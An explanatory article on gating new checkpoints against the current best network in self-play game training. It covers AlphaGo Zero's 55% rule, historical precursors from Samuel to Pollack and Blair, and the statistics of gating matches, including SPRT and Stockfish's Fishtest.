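# Gating new checkpoints against the current best in self-play training

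## What is a gate in self-play training, and how did AlphaGo Zero's work?

In self-play training, a game-playing program learns from games against itself or its own earlier versions. Training produces many successive versions, and the system needs a rule for choosing which one plays the next batch of training games. A gate is a rule that lets a new version take over only if it reaches a set score in a match against the current best version. The best-known gate belonged to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. A new version had to win more than 55% of a 400-game match.

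AlphaGo Zero followed AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Unlike AlphaGo, which first learned by imitating human experts, AlphaGo Zero started with random play and used almost nothing beyond the rules. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0 (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, *Nature*, 2017). A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days.

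### The parts of a self-play program

Such a program is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes a board position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each possible move; in Go there are 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.

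The program chooses a move by running a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations from the current position, rather than simply playing the move with the highest policy probability. Each simulation in the search follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result is added to the running average of every move along the line. To choose which line to follow, the search combines each move's average result so far with a bonus that favours moves with a high policy probability but few visits. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that at first favours a move that wins a pawn. The search then finds a dangerous reply, and more of the remaining simulations go to a safer move.

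When the simulations are finished, the program picks a move based on how often the search visited each one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors moves with more visits. At a temperature of 1, it picks at random in proportion to visits, and at a temperature near zero it always takes the most-visited move.

Search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so the network can learn from it without a human teacher. Training moves the network's policy toward the distribution of visits in the search, and its value estimate toward the actual result of the game. The improved network then guides a better search, which supplies better training examples.

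Each training step adjusts the parameters once, using a small random batch of positions from a replay buffer, which stores recent games and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. Neighbouring positions within a game are very similar, so mixing positions from many games gives each batch a broader range of openings, middlegames and endings, as Braun explains. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment in training.

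Researchers usually report the strength of these programs on the Elo scale, where a difference in points predicts the expected score between two players. A player's score is its wins plus half its draws, as a share of games played. Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019), in *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, give the usual formula for the expected score of player A against player B, where R stands for a player's rating:

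E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. Read the other way, a score of 55%, the level of AlphaGo Zero's gate, corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. (In their *Nature* paper Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant e in place of 10, which would make a 200-point lead worth only 62%. Their own caption gives 75%, so the printed version is probably a slip.)

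The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, had 4,858. That 327-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 87%. AlphaGo Zero won their 100-game match 89 to 11, though the match allowed far more thinking time than the games used to calculate the ratings.

### AlphaGo Zero's loop, step by step

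AlphaGo Zero's training system had three parts that ran at the same time: one generated games, one trained the network and one tested new checkpoints. Here, the incumbent is the current best network, which generates the training games, and a candidate is a new checkpoint proposed to replace it.

The loop starts with the incumbent playing 25,000 games against itself, using 1,600 simulations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds. To vary the games, the program sets the temperature to 1 for the first 30 moves, so it often plays something other than its top-ranked move, and then drops it to near zero. It also mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search, which gives every legal move some chance of being tried. To save computation, the program resigns games that look clearly lost, but it plays one game in ten to the end regardless, to check that fewer than 5% of resignations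 are in games it could have won.

Meanwhile the optimiser, the part that trains the network, draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 self-play games. Every 1,000 training steps it saves a checkpoint, which becomes a candidate.

The evaluator then plays 400 games between the candidate and the incumbent. Each side again runs 1,600 simulations per move, but the temperature stays near zero for the whole game, so each side always plays the move its search visited most. Silver and colleagues chose this setting to get the strongest possible play from both networks. Some randomness remains because the search randomly rotates or reflects each position before the network evaluates it.

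A candidate that wins more than 55% of the games, or at least 221 of the 400, becomes the new incumbent. The AlphaGo Zero paper's wording is "wins by a margin of > 55%", which, read literally, would require a far more lopsided result. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and the later projects that copied the rule interpret it as a 55% win rate. AlphaGo Zero's training counted every game as a win or a loss, so score and win rate are the same here. The new incumbent generates the next self-play games and is the opponent the next candidate has to beat.

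If the candidate falls short, the incumbent stays and goes on generating games. The optimiser keeps training the newest network whatever the result of the match, so the next candidate is the rejected one plus another 1,000 steps of training. Each candidate plays the incumbent, which may be several checkpoints old, so small gains can add up over failed attempts until a candidate passes. Suppose that every 1,000 steps added 10 Elo points. The first candidate after a promotion would have an expected score of only 51% and would probably fail. If the incumbent had still not been replaced by the fourth attempt, the candidate would be 40 points ahead, with an expected score just under 56%.

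In the three-day run, the optimiser took 700,000 training steps and produced 700 checkpoints, about one every six minutes. The program played 4.9 million self-play games, or 196 blocks of 25,000, so three or four candidates came up for testing during each block. The replay buffer held 20 blocks. A new incumbent's first block therefore made up only 5% of the data the optimiser sampled from, and at the run's average rate it took about seven hours to replace all the games in the buffer. Promotions therefore changed the training data gradually, and a mistaken promotion would have done the same.

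AlphaGo Zero clearly used a gate, but readers can easily miss it. The main text of the *Nature* paper describes self-play games as coming from the "latest" network, and only the Methods section describes the match. In DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) also go from updating the network to playing new games with it, without mentioning a match. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe the 55% match again in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, when they list what changed in the successor program, AlphaZero, which had no such match.

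### The reasons for the gate, and its three jobs

Silver and colleagues tested each checkpoint before using it "to ensure we always generate the best quality data", and they set the threshold at 55% "to avoid selecting on noise alone".

The first reason for a gate is that the quality of the training examples depends on the network that plays the games. Each example trains the network to predict the visits in the search and the winner of the game. If a weak network plays, its searches settle on worse moves, and the results reflect how positions turn out when both sides play badly. Neural networks do not improve steadily at every training step, so the newest checkpoint can be worse than an older one. Without a test, a bad checkpoint would immediately start producing examples, which would stay in the buffer for hours.

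When two equally strong players play 400 games, chance typically moves the result about 10 wins (one standard deviation) away from 200–200. If the bar were 50%, a candidate only as strong as the incumbent would pass about half the time. A bar of 221 wins is roughly two standard deviations above an even split.

Both reasons are plausible, but Silver and colleagues did not report a run without the gate, so their paper cannot show how much the gate contributed to AlphaGo Zero's strength.

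The gate also did more than the first reason suggests. It did three separate jobs:

- choosing which network generates the training games;
- setting the baseline that the next candidate has to beat;
- choosing the final player, since the last incumbent is the best network that the run has found.

The third job is mostly implicit in the paper, but it shows in the sample games. Silver and colleagues divided each run into 20 periods and, for each period, printed a game by the best player "as selected by the evaluator".

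The gate's mistakes matter differently for each of its jobs. If a candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent passes by luck, little harm is done because the training games are no worse than before. If a slightly weaker one passes, the games get slightly worse and the next candidate has an easier opponent. If that happens at the end of the run, the developers are left with a weaker program than they could have had.

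A developer can also keep only one of a gate's jobs. In Braun's chess program, a 2026 system trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, the updated network starts generating games after each block of training without having to beat its predecessor. The program uses matches as a gate only to decide when a larger network may replace a smaller one. The larger network trains from scratch on the stored games, so it would be a poor replacement until it caught up. The program also plays regular matches against Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, but these are not a gate because they only measure progress and don't affect which network is used.

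### What the test matches cost

Test games use computing power that could have gone into more self-play. They also contribute nothing to training directly, because the replay buffer holds only self-play games.

The gate added little to AlphaGo Zero's computation. The program played 4.9 million self-play games over 700 checkpoints, or 7,000 games per checkpoint. If the evaluator tested every checkpoint, the 400 test games for each added a little under 6%, or 280,000 games over the whole run. Both kinds of game used 1,600 simulations a move, so the number of games roughly measures computation. The 40-day run had 29 million self-play games and 3.1 million training steps, which works out to about 9,400 games per checkpoint and an overhead of just over 4%.

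Even a small share of such a run involves many moves of Go. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) reports that games on the full-size board often last more than 250 moves. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 250-move game takes 100 seconds, and 400 such games would take about 11 hours to play one after another. With a new checkpoint every six minutes, the evaluator would have needed to play more than 100 games at once to keep up.

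The share grows quickly when a project generates fewer games between tests. The Go experiments in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) used 400-game matches, as AlphaGo Zero did, and nearly the same threshold, at least 55%, but generated only 2,000 self-play games per cycle, so the overhead was 20%. On a far smaller scale, Wang and colleagues trained programs to play Othello on a 6×6 board with an open-source version of AlphaZero that includes a gate. By default, they played 40 test games for every 50 self-play games.

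| Training run | Self-play games per candidate | Test games per candidate | Extra games |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | about 7,000 | 400 | 6% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | about 9,400 | 400 | 4% |
| Go, *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| 6×6 Othello, Wang and colleagues | 50 | 40 | 80% |

Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the match while keeping everything else the same. Training took 33.5 hours with 20 test games per cycle, 44.0 hours with 40, and 57.4 hours with 100. The three settings did not differ significantly in Elo, and the researchers suggested that a short match with a somewhat higher threshold might be the best choice. This is weak evidence, because they trained only one program per setting. The timings are also uneven, since going from 20 to 40 games added 10.5 hours while the next 60 games added only 13.4. Still, the gate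 can clearly take up a large part of the training time in a small project.

One way to run the matches with less computation is to play fewer games with less search. KataGo, an open-source Go program, borrowed the idea of the match from AlphaGo Zero, and its paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), calls the match a "gating" test. KataGo's candidates played 200 games, with searches capped at 300 positions (later 400), and had to win only 100 of them. That is half as many games as AlphaGo Zero used and, at first, less than a fifth of the search per move. However, the lower threshold removes the protection against noise that AlphaGo Zero's higher one provided.

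Another way is to stop the match once the result is clear. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) did this with a player modelled on AlphaGo Zero, recalculating a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's win rate as the match went on. The match ended when the whole interval lay above or below 50%. It also ended when the interval became narrower than 10 percentage points, in which case the incumbent kept its place. Two evenly matched players take roughly 400 games to reach that point, so a close match is about as long as AlphaGo Zero's, but a candidate that wins 21 of its first 30 games has already passed.

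## Where did the accept-if-better rule come from?

The rule is much older than AlphaGo Zero. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, used a version of it in the 1950s in a program that learned to play checkers. In the 1990s it reappeared in evolutionary computation, a field in which programs improve through random variation and selection. Computing time was scarce in both periods, so the matches were often very short, and researchers ran into several of the problems that designers of later gates also faced.

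### Samuel's Alpha and Beta

Samuel's program chose its moves by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many moves each side had available. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explains that the program learned by adjusting the weights and by swapping weak features for others from a reserve list. It used 16 of the 38 features at a time. Samuel kept one more feature, the balance of pieces, out of the learning so that the program always had a fixed goal.

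He first had the program learn while playing both sides, without much success. He then split it into two players. Alpha changed its scoring formula during the game, by comparing its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead one turn later. Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. When the game ended, a neutral part of the program judged the result:

- If Alpha won, or stood ahead when the program cut the game off, Beta took over Alpha's current formula.
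- If Beta won or stood ahead, Alpha got a black mark.
- After a set number of black marks, usually three, the program set the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero.

Beta corresponds to the incumbent in AlphaGo Zero, and Alpha to the candidate. But Samuel's match was a single game, and Alpha also learned from it.

The drastic change after three black marks was Samuel's answer to what he called "secondary maxima". A secondary maximum is a formula that is not the best possible, but that any small change makes worse, so a player that only makes small changes gets stuck there. Samuel reasoned that if Beta was at a secondary maximum, Alpha might lose more than half its games until it happened on a formula that could beat Beta. He saw some signs of this, but thought he would need many more games to be certain.

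In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It won 3, 6, 5 and 2 games in successive blocks of seven. The program's play seemed to improve throughout, from extremely poor in the first block to roughly that of "a better-than-average player" in the last. Alpha's wins could fall while the program improved because every win also gave Beta a new formula, and a better Beta was harder to beat.

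Samuel saw that Beta could copy Alpha after a chance win. Alpha might also gain an advantage early in a game and then let its formula deteriorate before the end. He therefore required a majority of wins before Beta changed in a second series. Alpha won 18 of the first 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6, and the learning was much more stable. It is unclear how much the stricter rule contributed, because Samuel made at least three other changes to the learning procedure at the same time. A programming error also disabled Beta's updates for part of the series, so Alpha played an outdated opponent.

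The program's hand-made list of features, rather than the rule, probably limited it in the end. Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that this kind of learning was fast but soon levelled off because the list was inadequate. In 1965 the world checkers champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against the program by mail.

### Pollack and Blair's backgammon champion

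In Samuel's program, Alpha learned from individual moves, and the result of the game only determined whether Beta would copy Alpha. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) dropped the learning from moves and trained a network only by accepting or rejecting random changes.

Pollack and Blair wanted to explain the success of TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM that had become one of the world's best backgammon players through self-play. TD stands for temporal difference, a method that adjusts a network's estimate for one position towards its estimate for a later one. They suspected that TD-Gammon's success came mostly from the game and from self-play, so they replaced temporal difference learning with a much weaker method, hill-climbing.

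Their network had 3,980 weights, all set to zero at the start. It rated the position after each legal move and picked the best, without doing any search. In each round, or generation, the system copied the current champion, added a little random noise to the copy's weights and played it against the champion. In the first version, this challenger replaced the champion if it won more than half the games. The networks improved rapidly and then "sank into mediocrity".

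Pollack and Blair blamed the short matches. It can take hundreds of games to tell which of two similar backgammon players is better, and with fewer games a well-tested champion can lose its place to a lucky novice. They called this the "Buster Douglas effect", after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990. Playing hundreds of games per challenger would have been too slow, so they looked for a faster way to protect the champion.

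One measure was to play the games in pairs. Both games of a pair used the same dice rolls, with the order of play reversed, so two identical networks would always win one game each. The other measure was to move the champion only slightly when a challenger succeeded:

champion := 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

Since the challenger is the champion plus some noise, moving the champion one-twentieth of the way toward the challenger adds only one-twentieth of that noise. A challenger that wins by luck therefore does little damage. The network that takes over is a blend that has not yet played a game, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it was the network that won the match.

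At first the challenger had to win three games out of four. Pollack and Blair were surprised that successful challenges became more common as the champion improved. They argued that a small change to a good network leaves most of its moves unchanged, so the challenger still plays competently and needs only a few better choices to win. With so few games per match, though, the more frequent changes also let the champion drift. After about 20,000 generations, its results began to falter against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Pollack and Blair therefore adopted a schedule that made the match harder to win as training went on. The last column below gives the chance that a challenger would pass if every game were an independent coin toss.

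| Generations | Wins needed | Chance of passing by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 | 3 of 4 | 31% |
| 10,000 to 70,000 | 5 of 6 | 11% |
| After 70,000 | 7 of 8 | 4% |

The true figures are lower for two very similar networks, because with paired dice each will often win one game of a pair. At every stage the challenger was allowed only one loss, and the system stopped the match at the second, so most matches were shorter than those listed in the table.

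The champion started out losing every game to Pubeval. It won about 33% of games after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000. The best player that Pollack and Blair evolved won about 45%.

When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule and settings, only one player was competitive. In the other nine runs, the threshold had gone up before enough challengers were succeeding, which made success even rarer. They then raised the threshold only when more than 15% of challengers had succeeded over 1,000 generations. All ten new players were competitive, though none was quite as good as the original. The right strictness for a gate therefore depended on how often candidates were passing, which differed from run to run.

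### Why it worked in backgammon, and Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair did not think hill-climbing would work in most games. The usual problem with self-play, they argued, is that the two players settle into a "mediocre stable state". In chess, for example, a champion could protect itself from challengers by steering for draws or always playing the same style of game, so it would rarely lose but also rarely learn anything.

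Backgammon makes this difficult because it has no draws, the dice keep putting players in unfamiliar positions, and comebacks are common. Pollack and Blair took positions from games that their final network played against itself, and estimated each side's chances by playing out every position 200 times. As long as the two sides' pieces could still get in each other's way, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so an early mistake seldom decides the game. In Monopoly, by contrast, an early lead tends to grow, even though that game also uses dice.

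A further experiment supports using the champion as the opponent. Pollack and Blair had the champion and the challenger each play a third network with the same dice, and the champion changed only if it lost all its games and the challenger won all of its own. They tried three fixed opponents, saved from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the original run. Learning against the weakest was fast at first and then tapered off, while learning against the strongest was very slow at first. All three did worse than a version that used the current champion as the opponent, which kept the chance of winning near 50%. The explanation based on the dynamics of backgammon has less evidence, since Pollack and Blair tested no other game.

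Tesauro disputed the comparison with his own program. His *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) reports tests of his 1992 networks against Pubeval over 10,000 games each. The network with the same number of hidden units as Pollack and Blair's won 55.7%, compared with 40–45% for theirs. He estimated the gap at roughly 400 to 550 points on the rating scale used in human tournaments, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

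Tesauro also suggested that hill-climbing never beat Pubeval because it had found only a weighted sum. Pubeval itself rates positions with simple weighted sums, so a network that can represent more complicated relationships between the pieces ought to beat it. When he repeated the experiment, his best result was 41%, and the weights were still very small when progress stopped. A network of this type with such small weights behaves almost exactly like a weighted sum.

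Tesauro's figures show that TD-Gammon was stronger than the player trained with random changes and very short matches, which undercuts the claim that TD learning was inessential to TD-Gammon's success. They are still consistent with the more modest finding, which Tesauro himself called surprising, that this method can produce a decent backgammon player.

### Past champions as opponents and as judges

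Other researchers in the 1990s worked on competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve against each other. A common test case has robot predators that try to catch robot prey. Each side's success depends on the opponents it meets, so researchers worried that the two sides would keep adapting to each other without getting any better. Predators might learn to catch the current prey but lose the ability to catch an earlier kind, and the prey could then go back to their old behaviour. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) reports that the robots in early experiments consistently improved at first, then abandoned and rediscovered the same strategies over and over.

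In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame" to counter forgetting. It saves the best individual of every generation, and new individuals play opponents drawn at random from this archive. A new individual that has forgotten how to handle an old strategy will sometimes face it and score badly. The opponent pools of modern self-play programs use the same idea. The hall of fame changes only which opponents a new individual plays, whereas a gate requires it to beat a particular champion.

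The hall of fame helps, but it doesn't guarantee steady progress. Nolfi and Pagliuca ran it ten times on a predator-and-prey task and found overall progress with occasional periods of decline. A method without an archive did better. Every 20 generations, it tested modified robots against a full set of 80 opponents, including some they had not trained against, and let them replace existing robots only if they scored higher. This is also an accept-if-better rule, but a change that helps only against the current training opponents is less likely to pass. When the researchers played the best robots from four methods against each other, predators trained this way averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards quick captures, while those trained with the hall of fame averaged 0.28.

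Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen's "dominance tournament" keeps a list of champions, starting with the champion of the first generation. The champion of a later generation joins the list only if it beats every champion already on it. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) applied this rule to duels between simulated robots that gathered food and lost energy as they moved. When two robots collided, the one with more energy won the duel. One robot beat another by winning more of their 288 duels, which covered 144 arrangements of food from both starting sides.

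Suppose the list has reached d₄, and a new robot beats d₄ but loses to d₃. Under a rule like AlphaGo Zero's, which compares candidates only with the incumbent, the new robot would take over. The next candidate would then have to beat only this robot, so d₃ could come back as an apparent improvement. The dominance tournament rejects the new robot because it loses to d₃, so its list can never contain a circle of robots that each beat the one before.

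Stanley and Miikkulainen preferred this method to counting how many earlier champions a robot can beat. Under that count, a robot that beats 499 out of 500 opponents would rank above one that beats 498, even if it loses to the second robot head-to-head. Their method also takes fewer matches. Playing 500 generation champions against one another takes 124,750, while checking each of them against a list that ends up with 15 robots takes at most about 7,500.

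In 13 runs of 500 generations with their main method, the lists reached between 11 and 19 names, with an average of about 15. New names appeared less and less often, partly because each one had more predecessors to beat. In a 288-duel match, a player one place higher on the list won about 50 more duels than its opponent, and a player ten places higher won about 150 more.

The dominance tournament measured progress and did not decide which robots reproduced. For training, Stanley and Miikkulainen played each robot against four current champions and eight opponents from a hall of fame. The tournament's rule would be very strict as a gate, because a candidate that narrowly lost to one old champion would fail even if it easily beat all the others.

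## How reliable is a gate as a statistical test?

A gate tests a candidate over a limited number of games, so it can pass a candidate that is no better than the incumbent or reject one that is better. How often each error occurs depends on the length of the match, the score required to pass and the true difference in strength.

### Pass rates for AlphaGo Zero and KataGo

Suppose a candidate has the same chance p of winning every game, no game affects another, and there are no draws. The number of wins then follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible total. AlphaGo Zero's gate required more than 220 wins in 400 games, so the chance of passing is the sum of the probabilities of all totals from 221 upwards:

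P(pass) = Σ C(400, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(400 − k), for k = 221 to 400

C(400, k) is the number of ways to arrange k wins among 400 games. KataGo required at least 100 wins in 200 games, so the sum for its gate runs from k = 100 to k = 200.

| Candidate's true win rate | Elo difference | AlphaGo Zero's gate | KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −35 | under 0.01% | 9% |
| 48% | −14 | 0.2% | 31% |
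| 50% | 0 | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | +14 | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | +35 | 48% | 93% |
| 57% | +49 | 78% | 98% |
| 60% | +70 | 98% | 99.8% |

AlphaGo Zero's gate was good at rejecting candidates that were no better than the incumbent, but it also often rejected those that were slightly better. A candidate with a true win rate of 55% averages 220 wins, one short of the 221 required, so it fails slightly more than half the time. A candidate must be about 58 Elo points stronger than the incumbent to have a 90% chance of passing.

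A rejected AlphaGo Zero candidate could still pass after more training. If each checkpoint adds 10 Elo points, as in the earlier example, the first candidate after a promotion has a 7% chance of passing. The next three have chances of 18%, 37% and 60%, so the chance of another promotion within four attempts is about 80%.

KataGo's gate passes a candidate of equal strength slightly more than half the time because a 100–100 tie counts as a pass. It passes most stronger candidates using 200 games instead of 400, but it also passes nearly a third of candidates that are 14 Elo points weaker.

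### Lucky passes and false progress

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 700 checkpoints. If training had stalled and all 700 were exactly as strong as the incumbent, a 2% error rate would still have let about 14 pass by luck. Each of those would have needed at least 221 wins, an apparent lead of 37 Elo points, and they would have averaged about 224 wins, an apparent lead of 42.

Many projects track progress with a self-play Elo, which adds up the measured rating differences between successive versions. These 14 results would add almost 600 points to that rating without any real progress. Under KataGo's looser rule, about 370 of the 700 would pass with an average apparent lead of 19 points, adding nearly 7,000 points in total.

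Selection bias makes candidates that pass a gate look stronger than they are. A match result depends partly on strength and partly on luck, so a gate that selects for high results also favors lucky candidates. This applies even to candidates that are better than the current best. A candidate with a true lead of 14 points seldom passes AlphaGo Zero's gate, but when it does, its measured lead averages about 44 points.

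In *Promoting up to -50 ELO matches now*, Linscott (2018) announced a looser gate for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained through self-play. Some participants in the discussion that followed wanted to accept only networks with a positive result, which they thought would guarantee improvement. Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who also works on Stockfish's testing system, replied that if every network were equally strong, half the tests would still show a gain. Accepting only the networks that passed would then look like steady progress even though the program was not improving.

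He also objected to the project's progress graph, because it used the same matches for gating and for measuring progress. The bias disappears if the developers play a fresh match after the decision and base the rating only on that match. They can also measure strength against programs outside the training run. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* does this for KataGo, rating its networks against versions of two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

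### The sequential probability ratio test

Each AlphaGo Zero gating match lasted 400 games, even if the candidate was far ahead or behind after 100. A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) checks the evidence after every game and ends the match once the evidence is strong enough.

The developer first chooses two hypotheses. H₀ might be that the candidate wins 50% of its games, and H₁ that it wins 55%. The test then keeps a running total called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which measures how much better H₁ explains the results than H₀ does:

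LLR = W · ln(w₁/w₀) + D · ln(d₁/d₀) + L · ln(l₁/l₀)

W, D and L are the numbers of wins, draws and losses so far. The lowercase letters are the probabilities of those results under each hypothesis. Debian's copy of *SPRT.cpp* from Leela Zero's code uses this formula and estimates the draw rate from the games played so far.

The developer also chooses two error rates. Alpha is the chance of passing a candidate when H₀ is true, and beta is the chance of rejecting one when H₁ is true. The match continues while

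ln(β / (1 − α)) < LLR < ln((1 − β) / α)

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are −2.94 and +2.94. In a game without draws, each win in the 50%-against-55% test adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095, and each loss subtracts 0.105. A match might go like this:

| Games | Wins | Losses | LLR | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 0.70 | continue |
| 200 | 113 | 87 | 1.60 | continue |
| 300 | 172 | 128 | 2.91 | continue |
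| 301 | 173 | 128 | 3.00 | accept the candidate |

This test, the SPRT, takes about 530 games on average if either hypothesis is exactly true. That is longer than AlphaGo Zero's match, but AlphaGo Zero's gate rejects a candidate whose true win rate is 55% about half the time, while the SPRT rejects it only 5% of the time. A fixed-length match would need nearly 1,080 games to get both error rates down to 5%. The SPRT averages only about 200 games for a candidate that wins 60%, and about 120 for one that wins 40%. It takes longest, around 860 games, when the candidate's true win rate is midway between the two hypotheses.

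A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) takes more games on average when its two hypotheses are closer together in Elo. In *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, Michel Van den Bergh points out that the expected number of games is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the expected number of games.

### How Stockfish uses it

Stockfish's developers mostly test changes to the program's code, called patches, but they test new neural networks the same way. Volunteers' computers play the games through a system called Fishtest. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that a patch must normally pass two SPRTs. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move, and in the second it has six times as long.

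The gains are so small that detecting them takes a very large number of games. One patch, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026), passed the first test after 89,472 games, with 396 more wins than losses, and the second after 95,880, with 439 more. These results suggest a gain of about 1.5 Elo points, which AlphaGo Zero's gate would almost never have detected.

Fishtest also scores games in pairs. Both games of a pair start from the same opening with the colours reversed, so an opening that favours White helps each version once. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* reports that scoring in pairs saves substantial testing resources. In the first test of the patch above, the results of pairs varied only about half as much as they would have if the two games had been independent, so this method gave the same precision with about half the games.

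Developers are told never to stop a standard test early, unless they find a critical bug soon after it starts. Stopping by hand when the score looks good would bring back selection bias, as would trying endless variants of the same idea. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* suggests a limit of four or five variants. If each attempt took one test with a 5% false-positive rate, five attempts at a useless idea would have a 23% chance of at least one pass. Requiring each attempt to pass two such tests cuts that to about 1%.

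For patches that simplify the code, the developers use a more lenient test. Its hypotheses are a loss of 1.75 and a gain of 0.25 on Fishtest's own version of the Elo scale. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026) shows the test still in use in August 2026. A patch that doesn't change playing strength has about a 90% chance of passing each stage. The developers accept the greater risk of a small loss in exchange for simpler code.

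The Stockfish project measures its overall progress separately, as Van den Bergh advises. Stockfish 18's gain of up to 46 Elo points, for example, was measured in tests against Stockfish 17, not by adding up the results of the patches that passed.

### Stopping on a confidence interval

The player in *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* used the simpler stopping rule described earlier, based on a 95% confidence interval for the candidate's win rate. The researchers used the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of win rates consistent with a result, with a small correction because wins come in whole numbers. For the whole interval to lie above 50% after n games, the candidate's wins W must satisfy:

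W > n/2 + 0.98√n + 0.5

That means 61 wins in 100 games or 115 in 200. The longest matches last about 400 games, where the formula requires 221 wins, the same number as AlphaGo Zero's gate. But by then the candidate has had hundreds of chances to pass, so a candidate only as strong as the current best passes more often than the 2% of the time it would under AlphaGo Zero's gate.

A 95% interval is designed for a single check. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner between equal players rises from 5% to about 14%, and half of those mistakes favour the candidate. The researchers acknowledged that their rule did not give exactly 95% confidence, but thought it precise enough for choosing which network should generate training games. The SPRT avoids this increase in errors because its limits allow for a check after every game.

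### Draws and repeated games

The calculations so far assume that every game is decisive and independent. In chess, neither is a safe assumption.

A draw gives little information about which of two similar players is better. Suppose half the games are drawn and the candidate wins 55% of the rest. Its score is only 52.5%, and its chance of scoring more than 55% in 400 games falls from 48% without draws to about 7%. An equal candidate's chance also falls, from 2% to about 0.2%, so the same threshold is much stricter. The match would need about twice as many games to measure the difference as reliably as it would without draws. Fishtest deals with this by setting its hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which adjusts for how much the results vary, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate.

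Repeated games are a more serious problem because they make the evidence look stronger than it is. If two programs always chose the same move in the same position, a 400-game match would contain only two different games, one with each side moving first. Real matches usually have some variation, but perhaps not enough. If a match consists of 40 different games, each repeated ten times, a candidate only as strong as the current best passes AlphaGo Zero's gate by winning at least 23 of the 40. This happens 21% of the time, compared with 2% if all 400 games are different.

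In 2018, Linscott reported that the games in a Leela Chess Zero match usually followed a single opening. Van den Bergh considered this a more serious flaw in the progress graph than selection bias. Each match measured strength only in the openings the networks preferred at the time, and those preferences changed during training, so the results could not simply be added up.

The ratings partly supported his concern. Adding up the matches between networks 83 and 92 put the newer one 130 points behind, but it was 20 points ahead when the two played each other. Even with 500 independent games per match, chance would typically produce a discrepancy of only about 40 points, not 150. Selection bias can't explain the gap either, since it would have made the newer network look too strong. The narrow openings are a plausible cause, although a cycle, in which each version beats the one before without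 any overall progress, could have a similar effect.

Developers can vary the games by starting them from prepared openings or by adding some randomness to the moves. KataGo's gate varied the board size and kept some randomness in the choice of moves. Van den Bergh thought prepared openings were necessary for measuring Elo, but not for gating in a project whose program was meant to learn without human knowledge.

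### Choosing a threshold

A strict gate loses small gains, and a loose one admits regressions. Which costs more depends on how often candidates really are better. Suppose that some candidates are 35 Elo points stronger than the incumbent and all the others are 14 points weaker. The pass rates in the first table then give the following average results for 100 candidates, if the gains and losses of those that pass simply add up:

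| Share of candidates that are better | AlphaGo Zero's gate | KataGo's gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +165 Elo | −60 Elo |
| 50% | +840 Elo | +1,410 Elo |

When good candidates are rare, the loose gate accepts so many weaker ones that the program gets worse. The strict gate rejects too many real improvements when half the candidates are good.

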